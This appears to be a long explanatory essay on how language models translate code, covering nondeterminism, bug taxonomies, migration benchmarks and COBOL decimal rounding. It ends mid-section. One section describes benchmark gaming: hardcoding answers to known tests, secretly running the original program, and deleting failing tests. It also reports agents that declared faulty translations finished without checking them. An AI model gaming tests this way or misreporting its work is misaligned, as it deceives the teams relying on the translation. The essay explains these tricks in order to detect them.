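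Asking a model to compare the two programs afterwards may not reveal the difference. *EquiBench* (2025) tests how well models judge whether two programs are equivalent. Accuracy reached 91.2% for pairs that differed only in their variable names, but on the hardest kinds of pair it was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The models tested are nearly two years old, and newer ones probably do better.

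A model may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Trail of Bits suggests that a warning about overflow depends on whether the training examples covered the difference, whether the model recalls it while translating, and whether it treats it as worth mentioning. The essay's test doesn't show which of these factors explains a missing warning. It used one short function and reported one answer from each model, so it also doesn't show how often models miss overflow in general. A prompt that asked about edge cases might well have produced a warning.

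Even a model that knows every rule of both languages lacks the author's unstated assumptions. Trail of Bits describes an example from Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied source code. The tool crashed for a user, who asked Claude to fix it. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and rewrote it as a loop. Very deep recursion can crash a Python program, but this function's inputs limited it to a few levels, which wasn't obvious from the code. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the unit tests failed. The actual cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS treats as the same name by default.

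### Temperature and rounding

The imprecision described so far would exist even if a model always gave the same answer. Random sampling adds variation on top. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores z into probabilities using a setting called *temperature*, T:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model translates the C expression `a / b` and scores `//` three points above `/`, with every other token far behind. At a temperature of 1, `//` has a probability of 95.3%, and about one translation in 21 contains `/` instead. At 0.5, only about one in 400 does. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, so it should write `//` every time, which makes the output more consistent but still wrong for −7.

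In practice, output can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the load from other users can alter the last digits of a logit. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ.

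Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows how large the effect can be. The lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. This made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

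A user sees variation because the batches change. The lab found that when a model is generating text, the same batch gives the same result every time. Many people had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but this hardly matters during generation.

Different hardware can also change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across these combinations was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points on a set of easy programming tasks. It reached 9 points for one reasoning model on a hard mathematics test, because a swapped token early in a long chain of reasoning can change everything that follows. Calculating in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision removed nearly all of the variation.

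### Determinism and correctness

Trail of Bits wrote its essay in reply to people who expect programmers to stop reading code soon. These people compare objections to LLMs with some programmers' earlier resistance to C, which gave them less control than assembly language. Trail of Bits argues that the comparison overlooks determinism, which means always producing the same output from the same input. Programmers can build on a compiler's output without reading it because the compiler is deterministic and preserves the code's meaning. An LLM guarantees neither, so Trail of Bits concludes that programmers need to review and test its output thoroughly, at least until better tools can prove that the output preserves the meaning.

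The conclusion is reasonable, but determinism is the weaker half of the argument. In the essay's example, three models from different companies gave the same answer, so the problem was the edge case they all ignored, not variation.

A fixed translator can also be wrong every time. The user theeshallnotknowethme (2021) reported in *2to3 does not support integer division fixing* that 2to3, a transpiler from Python 2 to Python 3, left the line `x = 2 ** 8 / 5 / 7` unchanged. In Python 2, `/` between two whole numbers rounds down, but in Python 3 it keeps the fraction, so the line sets `x` to 7 in Python 2 and about 7.31 in Python 3.

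Conversely, a translator whose output varies can be right every time. Here are three Python versions of the unsigned increment function:

```
return (n + 1) % 2**32
return (n + 1) & 0xFFFFFFFF
return 0 if n == 4294967295 else n + 1
```

They return the same number for every n that the C function accepts, so a model that picked one of them at random would always be correct. Similarly, both answers about Feynman's birthplace are true, because Queens is part of New York City.

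Making a model more deterministic can make it less accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained small models to widen the gap between their two highest-scoring tokens, so that rounding would swap them less often. On a set of maths problems, swaps fell by 35%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The training made the models favour their top token more strongly, whether or not that token was right.

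Determinism still has practical value. A team recompiles its program after every change and can't inspect the result each time, so it needs a compiler that behaves predictably. If the team translates an old program only once, then saves, reviews and tests the Python file, it doesn't matter that a second run would have produced a different file. The variation becomes a problem if the team regenerates the whole translation whenever the C source changes, because the earlier review no longer covers the code in use.

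No translator, deterministic or not, can recover an intention that the source doesn't express. When a user complained that 2to3 should have turned a `/` into `//`, the Python developer Dickinson (2011) replied that the tool "has no way of knowing" whether the programmer intended whole-number division, because the variable might hold a fraction. Zadka and van Rossum describe a script that monitored the program as it ran and then suggested changes. It could detect which kinds of number the program had divided, but not which result the programmer wanted.

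Experienced programmers can miss such assumptions even in their own code. *Signed Overflow* reports that a new GCC warning about overflow flagged code in GCC itself that relied on wraparound.

Medical software has had the same problem. *WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes a file format for heart recordings and other body signals, with an original library in C. The library adds up the samples in a recording and stores the sum as a signed 16-bit checksum, which is used later to check whether the data has changed. The sum is allowed to overflow, so if the samples add up to 40,000, the checksum is −25,536. Later software in other languages reduced the sum to 16 bits in different ways, so the same recording could get different checksums. As a result, many public datasets carry inconsistent checksums.

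Sameni used AI to port the library to seven languages and decided in advance which behavior counted as intended. The reference was the C source code, not its documentation or a later version, and the ports had to match its output except for a list of deliberate changes. Every port except the C++ one includes a layer that imitates C's integer arithmetic. All seven ports passed all 1,098 tests against the original C programs.

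## The 2024 study that classified 1,748 translation bugs

Overflow and division account for only a few of the mistakes that LLMs make when they translate code. *Lost in Translation*, which Pan, Ibrahimzada and colleagues (2024) presented at ICSE, a major software engineering conference, was the first large attempt to classify the rest. They had seven LLMs translate code between five languages, then spent 630 person-hours working out what went wrong in the best model's failed translations. All seven models date from 2023, so the success rates are out of date, but researchers still use the same test programs and similar categories.

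### From exercises to real projects

The test material was 1,700 pieces of code in C, C++, Go, Java and Python, with 10,858 tests. Nearly all were short programs or functions from three existing collections, CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus. The other 37 were files from two real projects, Apache Commons CLI (in Java) and Click (in Python), which both help programs read the options a user types on the command line. Most of the code was translated into several languages, which made 6,197 tasks and, with seven models, 43,379 translations.

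Each prompt named the two languages, included the source code and asked for a translation. A translation succeeded if it compiled, ran without errors and passed its tests. The table shows results for the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and StarCoder, an open model trained on code.

| Collection | Translation tasks | Tests | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNet | 4,000 | 1,000 | 82.0% | 37.3% |
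| AVATAR | 1,996 | 6,255 | 61.5% | 13.0% |
| EvalPlus | 164 | 2,682 | 79.3% | 22.0% |
| Commons CLI | 22 | 310 | 13.6% | 0% |
| Click | 15 | 611 | 0% | 0% |

Overall scores ranged from 2.1% for a version of the open model Vicuna to 47.3% for GPT-4. Each score is an unweighted average across the five collections, so Click's 15 files count as much as CodeNet's 4,000 tasks. GPT-4 succeeded in about 75% of all tasks, failing 1,558 of 6,197.

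GPT-4 did even worse on the real projects than 13.6% suggests. That figure matches the three of 22 Commons CLI files that compiled, and Pan and colleagues note that no real-project translation got as far as running the tests. The three files were also very simple; one was an error class with a single method.

The models translated each file separately, without access to the files it depended on. GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, and Click's largest file has 2,436 lines of code. GPT-4's answers for nine Click files included an explanation that the translation was difficult or infeasible. Vals AI's results show that current models do far better on whole programs.

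For every model, translations also tended to fail more often when the code had more tests, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.85. CodeNet has only one test per program, so its 82% probably includes some wrong translations that the single test missed.

### Loud and silent errors

Across all seven models, 77.8% of the failed translations did not compile, 8.4% stopped with an error while running, 13.4% ran to the end but gave a wrong result, and 0.4% never finished.

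A compile error is *loud*, because the program can't run until someone fixes it. Crashes and endless loops are loud too, but only once the program reaches the faulty line. A wrong result is *silent*, because the program seems to work and users notice the error only if they know what the result should have been.

The figures overstate the share of translation errors that are easy to notice. The study counted a silent error, one that causes no compile failure or crash, only if a test caught it. Otherwise it counted the translation as a success. Most of the seven models were also weak and often broke the basic rules of the target language.

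The type of failure also varied with the target language. Between 86.0% and 96.6% of failed translations into Go were compile errors, compared with 55.9% to 61.6% for Python. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, which most languages allow. Many of the Go failures may therefore have been easy to fix.

### What was wrong with GPT-4's translations

To find the causes, eight people examined GPT-4's 1,558 failed translations. Each first drew up a list of categories from the Java-to-Python failures, and the group merged the lists. Two people then labelled each remaining set of failures, and all eight met whenever a bug didn't fit an existing category. The final list has 15 categories in five groups. Some translations had more than one bug, so the total was 1,748. The paper's introduction gives 1,725, a figure from an earlier version.

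| Group | Share of bugs | Source | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 33.5% | Java: `System.out.print("H"); System.out.println(Y - 1988);` | Python: `print("H", Y - 1988)` |
| Differences between the languages | 30.5% | C++: `const ld PI = atan2l(0, -1);` | Go: `PI = atan2l(0, -1)` |
| Dependencies and logic | 24.2% | Java: `return Collections.unmodifiableList(requiredOpts);` | Python: `return self.required_opts` |
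| Limits of the model | 6.6% | Any | English sentences in the middle of the code, or no output because the code was too long |
| Other | 5.1% | Any | Problems with the experiment's setup, such as memory |

In the data example, the Java program prints "H30" when Y is 2018, and the Python version prints "H 30". A person might not mind the extra space, but it could break another program that reads the output. The Go translation copies a C++ line that calculates π with a function Go doesn't have, so it doesn't compile. In the third example, the Java method returns a list that the caller can't change. The Python method returns the program's own working list, but the error has no visible effect until a caller edits that list, which also changes the program's settings.

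The largest category, at 24.3% of all bugs, was code that broke a rule of the target language, such as Go's ban on unused imports. Next, at 18.1%, was code that read its input incorrectly. In one example, the input line contained three numbers, but the translated C program read only two and used 0 for the third. Input bugs are probably much rarer in ordinary software. The programs in CodeNet and AVATAR read typed input, whereas only one input bug came from EvalPlus and none came from the real projects.

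Wrong data types made up another 11.5%. GPT-4 translated a Python function for lists of `float` numbers into Java with the type `Float`. Despite the similar names, Python's `float` has 64 bits and Java's `Float` has 32, so the Java version failed on a very large number.

Broken language rules, copied source syntax, missing imports and missing definitions nearly always produce error messages. Together they made up 37.7% of GPT-4's bugs, which suggests that its bugs produced error messages less often than the average for all seven models. Bugs in most other categories may or may not produce one. For example, a wrong type may stop a program from compiling or only make its results less precise.

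The real projects had a different mix of bugs. Limits of the model caused 29.4% of them, missing imports 27.4% and omitted code 15.7%. The projects also used language features that rarely appear in exercises. Commons CLI, for example, has two Java methods called `hasArg`, one that takes no argument and one that takes a true-or-false value. GPT-4 translated these into two Python methods with the same name, but in Python the second definition replaces the first.

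In *Rectifier*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2024) found broadly similar groups when they had four people sort 5,342 failed translations between C++, Java and Python.

| Error class | ChatGPT | StarCoder | CodeGen | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 43.9% | 25.4% | 23.3% | 27.0% |
| Syntax differences | 24.4% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| Dependencies | 16.8% | 10.3% | 15.2% | 14.7% |
| Logic | 8.0% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
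| Differences in meaning | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits of the model | 0.7% | 20.7% | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| Other | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

Different models often made the same mistake. One Java program contained the loop `for (int j = 1; count - j >= 0; j++)`, and all four models turned it into `for j in range(1, count + 1)`. Java checks the condition before every pass, whereas Python sets the range once at the start. If `count` begins at 3 and each pass subtracts `j` from it, the Java loop runs twice, but the Python loop runs three times without crashing.

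Because the mistakes were so similar, Yin and colleagues could train a small model to correct them. It repaired 6.4% to 24.4% of CodeLlama's failures, depending on the languages and the dataset, after being trained on failures from the other three models.

### Comparison with rule-based transpilers

Pan's team also tested three transpilers on some of the same programs.

| Translation | Transpiler | Transpiler's success rate | GPT-4's success rate |
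|---|---|---|---|
| C to Rust, CodeNet | C2Rust | 95.0% | 61.0% |
| C to Go, CodeNet | CxGo | 62.3% | 72.5% |
| Java to C#, CodeNet | JavaToCSharp | 0% | 49.0% |
| Java to C#, AVATAR | JavaToCSharp | 0% | 59.2% |

C2Rust did best, and its few failures were all compile errors. Of GPT-4's bugs in translating C to Rust, half were compile errors, 39.3% were crashes and 10.7% were wrong results. C2Rust probably did better partly because its output calls C's own functions for reading and printing, so it can't misinterpret the input format as GPT-4 often did. However, every program C2Rust produced contained unsafe Rust, compared with only three of GPT-4's. The 95% figure therefore measures how well C2Rust preserved the program's behaviour, including any memory faults that the owner may have wanted to remove.

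JavaToCSharp's result of zero is weak evidence about rule-based translation in general, because the tool's developers confirmed that they hadn't built it for complete migrations. CxGo's output depended on libraries written for the tool, and many of its bugs came from those libraries.

### Prompts with error messages

When a translation failed, the researchers tried again with a prompt that contained the original code, the faulty translation, and the error message or wrong output. If the program had given a wrong result, the prompt could also include the test input and the expected output.

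The success rate rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points across the four models tested. GPT-4 gained 12.3 points in the first round and 1.7 in a second, while the others gained between 2.0 and 3.6 in their only round. In the first round, GPT-4 fixed 58% of its compile errors, 48% of its wrong results and 45% of its crashes. Another 38% of the compile errors turned into a different kind of error, because code that compiles may still crash or give a wrong answer.

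The gain for wrong results may be overstated. CodeNet has one test per program, so a prompt that included the expected answer showed the model the only test used to check its next attempt. The method also can't help with errors that the tests miss.

### Failures caused by the test setup

A correct translation can fail its tests if the setup is wrong. In a May 2026 study, Rabbi and colleagues looked for such false failures in 6,164 translation tasks, which they sampled from CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus as Pan's team did. They gave the tasks to GPT-4o and two open models, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder. GPT-4o failed about 600, and three people inspected 150 of those failures. If a translation passed once they changed only the setup, they classed the failure as *evaluation-induced*.

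Some of these false failures would affect any model, and the study calls them *pipeline-induced*. For example, the usual command for compiling a C program, `gcc file.c -o file`, leaves out the option `-lm`, which adds C's mathematics library. A correct program that calculates a square root may fail to build as a result. A time limit set for fast C++ code can also be too short for a correct Python version.

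Other failures depend partly on the model. Magicoder mixed explanations into its code in about 5% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1%. Some translations contained the right function but never called it, so they printed nothing. The test setup also used an LLM to convert EvalPlus's Python tests into Java, and 5–10% of the conversions contained errors. The researchers distinguish all these problems from genuine translation errors, such as a faulty replacement for Python's `eval`, which runs text as code and has no direct counterpart in Java.

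The study doesn't give the overall share of failures that were pipeline-induced, so readers can't use it to calculate a corrected success rate for older models. The three inspectors also looked at different failures, so nobody can check how well their judgements agree.

False failures, meaning correct translations marked wrong because of the test setup, probably change the interpretation of GPT-4's results only a little. Pan's team converted the EvalPlus tests by hand and checked them, so faulty conversion by an LLM wasn't a problem there. They also examined every GPT-4 failure and put problems with the setup under "other", which made up only 5.1% of the bugs. They may have missed some, such as time limits that were too short. But missing compiler options can't explain why GPT-4 left out code or copied C++ functions into Go. Anyone correcting for false failures would also need to correct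 in the opposite direction for wrong translations that passed weak tests.

The weaker models' results are less certain. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) tested eight fairly small open models and found that the method of separating code from the surrounding text changed measured accuracy by about 53% on average, enough to turn a success rate of 20% into about 31%. Some of the 77.8% of failures that Pan's team recorded as compile errors may therefore have been usable code with an English sentence attached.

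### Errors in newer models

Better models make fewer obvious errors, such as compile errors, so wrong results become a larger share of their failures. In Kowalczuk and colleagues' tests, about 75% of the failures of Mistral, one of the weaker models, were compile errors and 10% were wrong results. For Codestral, the strongest, the shares were 32% and 22%. One round of repair raised Codestral's success rate from 56.3% to 70.3%, although some programs that now compiled still had faulty logic.

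*Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (2026) found the same pattern in translation from APL, an old and very compact language, into C#. Wrong results were the main cause of failure, and the models could correct compile errors and crashes most easily from feedback.

Translations into strict languages still contain many errors that the compiler catches. *SafeTrans* (2025) tested models on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust, and compile errors were the most common failure for every model. GPT-4o translated 54% of the programs correctly on the first attempt.

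Wrong types also remain common. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, examined 150 failed translations of whole classes (groups of related functions and data) by translators including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Syntax errors made up 8% of the failures, crashes 2% and logic errors 19.3%. Most of the other 70.7% involved types or names that didn't fit the rest of the program. Translations with both a type error and a logic error were counted only under types, so more than 19.3% probably had logic errors.

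Some of these type errors come from information missing from the source code. In one of the study's examples, a JavaScript function returns a list of numbers, and C# has several types for that. The model chose `int[]`, but the tests required `List<int>`. The JavaScript code doesn't specify which one the caller needs, so the model has to guess, as it does with *tu* and *vous*. But the C# compiler or the tests usually catch a wrong type.

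Tests written by a program's own developers can miss silent errors. *Kaizen* (2026) describes a differential-testing tool that generates many new inputs for translated scientific programs. The tool exposed six kinds of error, including wrong loop limits and missing statements, that compilation and the developers' fixed tests had missed.

Agents can run such comparisons themselves but often don't. In *ORCA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, translate 300 pieces of data-analysis code between software libraries, or between a library and the database language SQL. These tasks may produce a different mix of errors from ordinary code translation. The agent could run programs and read documentation but couldn't see the final tests. It failed 142 tasks, and only one of those attempts ended with an error message still showing. In 91 of the failures, the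 agent had run its own translation but never the original. In 28 it had run both without comparing the results, and in 22 it had compared them but missed the difference that mattered.

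## Whole programs and COBOL systems judged by hidden tests

An agent that never compares its translation with the original may submit a faulty program and report success. Benchmark makers therefore grade whole translated programs with *hidden tests*, which the model never sees. In October 2026 the best models passed about two thirds of the hidden tests on the most detailed public benchmark, but they rarely passed every test for any one program.

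### Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark

That benchmark is Vals AI's Code Migration, which has two parts. In the first, the model translates the 30 command-line programs mentioned earlier between Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++, for a total of 120 translations. In the second, it translates ten COBOL systems into Java. Some are open-source, and Vals AI built others to resemble business systems, with unusual file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

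The model works offline with the source program and a set of instructions. It submits the new program with a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building the program in a clean environment. The grader builds it and, for a command-line program, runs roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests. Each repository counts equally towards the overall score, so the command-line part has three times the weight of the COBOL part:

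overall score = (3 × command-line score + COBOL score) / 4

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best overall score on version 1, at 69.83%. The table shows it with some of the other 78 models.

| Model | Overall score | Command-line score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 69.8% | $75.83 | 3 h 20 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | 67.6% | $57.82 | 2 h 12 min |
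| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | 67.5% | $44.36 | 59 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | 63.5% | $6.51 | 1 h 36 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.06% | 60.1% | $112.10 | 1 h 49 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.62% | 37.5% | $0.94 | 1 h 45 min |

Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better translation. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within five points of the leader at less than a tenth of the cost.

The target language made little difference on average. Across all 79 models, mean pass rates ranged from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java. Rust's compiler is much stricter than Python's tools, so the gap would probably be wider if compile errors were still the main obstacle, as they were for the models of 2023. Some models were clearly weaker in one language, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which passed 76.6% of the tests in Java but only 55.6% in Rust.

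Vals AI has since replaced version 1 with version 1.1, on which the best score in November 2026 was 86.88%. Scores are comparable only within one version, so the 17-point rise in a month does not show that models improved by that much. Version 1.1 has revised tests and a different *harness*, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. A better harness or the repair of a faulty test can raise a model's score without any change to the model.

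### Passing most tests and passing all of them

Very different sets of translations can have the same average pass rate of two thirds. Vals AI also counted how many of the 120 command-line translations reached certain thresholds on version 1.

| Model | At least 50% of tests | At least 65% of tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73 | 64 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 51 | 0 |
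| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 48 | 0 |

At the time of this count, Fable 5 was the only model to have reproduced any command-line program exactly. The count probably predates the two models now at the top, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, since Vals AI's commentary still ranks GPT-6 Astra first and discusses neither of them. Either may also have reproduced some programs exactly.

Six out of 120 is 5%, so even with Fable 5, nearly all the translations would need some repair before they could replace the old programs.

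*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which has 21 real projects in eight languages, found average pass rates above 90% for projects with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the rates fell sharply for larger projects. A larger program has more places for a mistake, and its parts depend on each other in more ways. The models tested date from February 2026 or earlier, so the size at which pass rates fall sharply has probably changed since.

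Daniel Vaughan's *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which agents had to move whole projects from one set of underlying technologies to another. Eight leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 520 attempts at 20 tasks. Graders fully accepted only 5.4% of the attempts, about 28, and 13 of the tasks had no accepted solution. The similarity to Fable 5's 5% is a coincidence, because the tasks and the rules for acceptance were different.

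### How small error rates add up

A simple calculation shows why exact reproduction is so hard. Suppose a program has n tests, and the translation passes each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of passing them all is

P(all pass) = pⁿ

If test results are independent, a program with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 tests has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing them all. The table gives the result for other test counts in Vals AI's range.

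| Chance of passing each test | 100 tests | 200 tests | 400 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 81.9% | 67.0% |

To have an even chance of passing all 200 tests, a model would need about a 99.65% chance of passing each one. Reducing the error rate per test from 1% to 0.1% raises the average pass rate only from 99% to 99.9%, but it raises the chance of passing all 200 tests from 13.4% to 81.9%.

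Real tests aren't independent, however. Fable 5 got a perfect score in six of 120 attempts. If it had passed each test independently with a probability of 60.1%, its chance of a perfect score on even a 100-test program would have been about one in 10²².

A pass rate doesn't show how many faults a translation has, because many tests run the same code. If a translated program prints dates in the wrong format, every test whose output contains a date will fail until that one fault is corrected. In one task from *Legacy Bench*, a set of tasks on old code published by Factory, which sells coding agents, a single fault left 24 of 29 tests passing, a rate of 83%. Programs also differ in difficulty. A model may translate a small text tool perfectly and pass almost no tests on a large one, so its average pass rate is a poor guide to how it did on either.

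Dependence between tests can raise or lower the chance of a perfect result. Suppose again that a translation passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time. If one attempt in 100 fails every test and the rest fail none, 99% of attempts are perfect. If every attempt instead fails exactly two tests, the average pass rate is still 99%, but no attempt is perfect.

Like the second case, GPT-6 Astra had a high average and no perfect translation. Perhaps it consistently failed a few tests for unusual behaviour in most of the programs, such as the exact wording of an error message. The published averages don't show whether this happened. A team deciding whether to use a translation would learn more from a list of the failed tests, grouped by cause, than from the pass rate.

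### Cheating on migration benchmarks

A model can also pass tests without translating the program. Suppose it knows that one test runs a calculator with the options `--sum 2 3`. It could write this in Python:

```
if args == ["--sum", "2", "3"]:
    print("5")
```

The program passes the test but can't add any other numbers. With enough lines like these, a model could pass every test it has seen. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests in MirrorCode because a table of memorised answers is useless for inputs the model hasn't seen.

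A model can pass hidden tests by running the original program instead of translating it. If a supposed Rust translation secretly starts the old Python program and passes on its output, it will give the right answer to every test. Epoch AI prevents this by copying the model's code to a separate scoring environment that doesn't contain the original program. Vals AI has a checker that inspects each submission and scores it zero if the code wraps the original, copies its files or contains ready-made answers. The checker also confirms that the model used the requested language, because a model could otherwise return the source program unchanged and get full marks.

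Any migration test that checks only behaviour has this weakness. A migration is meant to change how a program is built while keeping what it does, and behavioural tests don't check whether the way it is built has changed. Vaughan draws the same lesson for ordinary software teams, where a reviewer who relies on behavioural tests alone can accept a migration that shouldn't pass.

An agent that can edit a project's tests can get rid of a failing test by deleting it. *FreshBrew* (2025) studied agents that updated Java projects to newer versions of the language, a smaller change than translation but one that often breaks old code. The benchmark requires each project to keep its *test coverage*, the share of its code that the tests run, which normally falls when an agent deletes tests. Under this rule, the best model, Google's now outdated Gemini 2.5 Flash, successfully updated 52.3% of 228 projects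 to Java 17.

The same precautions make sense outside benchmarks. A team can keep some of its tests away from the agent, run the translation on a machine without the old program, and check whether the agent has changed any test files. These steps are useful even if the team doesn't suspect the agent of dishonesty, because an agent that tries many changes until the tests pass may end up with one that passes them for the wrong reason.

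### Two very different scores for COBOL

According to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October 2026, COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems. Models have much less code and documentation to learn from in COBOL than in Python or JavaScript.

OpenAI built an evaluation in which a model translates COBOL programs into another language and must preserve their behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9%. If that is an average pass rate, a program with 200 tests would fail about four of them on average, and the figure wouldn't show how many programs passed every test. OpenAI was also testing its own model on its own evaluation.

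The post appeared with a second evaluation, MultiLangBench, which measures skill in unfamiliar languages rather than translation, since the model has no source program to follow. The model builds a database engine compatible with SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026).

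GPT-6.1 Sol seems to do far worse on Vals AI's COBOL systems. Its COBOL score on version 1 follows from the weighting:

COBOL score = 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5 ≈ 70%

The same calculation for other models gives a strange pattern.

| Model | Command-line score | COBOL score, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 17.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.8% | 60% |
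| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.2% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.1% | 40% |

Of the 30 models with the highest overall scores, 22 score 70% on COBOL after rounding, and none of the 79 models does better. Despite their equal scores, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mistral Large 4 are unlikely to be equally good at translating COBOL, since one is four times as good as the other at everything else. With ten systems, we would expect scores of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% if a model usually passed either all of a system's tests or none.

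Most likely, many models translated seven of the systems almost perfectly, and something blocked every model on the other three. Those three may be very difficult, or their tests or instructions may have had a fault that no translation could overcome. Vals AI does not explain the ceiling. If the tests were at fault, OpenAI's 97.9% should be compared with a score near 100% on the other seven systems, and the two evaluations would roughly agree. Repairing three broken systems could also raise an overall score by up to 7.5 points, which might explain part of the jump between versions 1 and 1.1.

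Other differences between the two evaluations could also matter. Vals AI's systems deliberately include terminal screens and data that persists between runs, which are harder to reproduce than a program that reads one file and writes another. The programs are probably also easier than those in Factory's benchmark, where COBOL accounted for 31 of the 44 unsolved tasks and migration had the lowest scores of any kind of work. One task in that benchmark involves a tree-structured database, money amounts stored two digits to a byte, and output in EBCDIC, a character code used on IBM mainframes.

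Character encoding alone can change a translated program's results. EBCDIC, the encoding used on mainframes, places letters before digits, whereas the encodings used on most other computers place digits first. A COBOL program on a mainframe would sort the product code AB before A7, and a simple Java translation would sort A7 before AB. If a later program relies on the old order, it may skip records without reporting an error.

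### A COBOL program that loses a cent

Money causes a more common problem. COBOL uses decimal arithmetic by default, while other languages usually default to floating point, as Tom's Hardware points out. Here is part of a COBOL program that calculates a year's interest at 29% on a credit card balance:

```
01 BALANCE    PIC 9(5)V99 VALUE 100.00.
01 YEAR-RATE  PIC 9V99    VALUE 0.29.
01 INTEREST   PIC 9(5)V99.

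COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * YEAR-RATE
```

`PIC 9(5)V99` reserves five digits before the decimal point and two after it. The program multiplies 100.00 by 0.29, gets exactly 29.0000 and stores 29.00. If the result has more than two decimal places, COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer adds `ROUNDED`. With a balance of 100.30, the exact interest is 29.087 and the program stores 29.08.

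A Java programmer might write the calculation like this:

```
double interest = Math.floor(balance * rate * 100) / 100;
```

The line multiplies by 100 to turn dollars into cents, drops the fraction and converts back. It looks like a careful copy of the COBOL. But a `double` is a binary floating-point number, and binary can't represent 0.29 exactly, just as decimal can't represent one third exactly. The stored value is about 0.28999999999999998. The computer then works as follows:

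1. It multiplies 100 by the stored rate and gets 28.999999999999996.
2. It multiplies by 100 and gets about 2899.9999999999995.
3. It drops the fraction, which leaves 2899 cents, or $28.99.

The calculation was off by about half a trillionth of a cent, and dropping the fraction turned that into an error of a whole cent. A translator who notices the missing cent may round to the nearest cent instead, which corrects the first balance but makes the second one wrong.

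| Version | Interest on $100.00 | Interest on $100.30 |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 29.00 | 29.08 |
| Java `double`, fraction dropped | 28.99 | 29.08 |
| Java `double`, rounded | 29.00 | 29.09 |
| Java `BigDecimal`, fraction dropped | 29.00 | 29.08 |

Java's `BigDecimal` type does decimal arithmetic and matches the COBOL on both balances:

```
BigDecimal interest =
    balance.multiply(rate).setScale(2, RoundingMode.DOWN);
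```

Even this can go wrong if the program creates the rate from a number instead of a string. `new BigDecimal("0.29")` is exact, but `new BigDecimal(0.29)` starts from the binary approximation, so the interest on $100.00 is $28.99 again.

Each wrong version passes a test that uses only one of the two balances, so a test suite would need both balances to reject both versions. A tester who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to choose these amounts. The error is small and raises no warning, but one cent on each of 100,000 accounts makes the total wrong by $1,000, and the bank's books no longer balance.

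Rounding to the nearest cent may look fairer than always rounding down, so a model might present it as an improvement. Whether it is one depends on the card agreement and on how other systems calculate the same amount. OpenAI notes that such systems may have incomplete documentation, that their original developers may have retired, and that important business rules may survive only in the code. The missing `ROUNDED` could be an oversight from decades ago or the only remaining record of a deliberate rule. The translation should keep rounding down until someone who knows the business decides otherwise.

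### Testing COBOL without a mainframe

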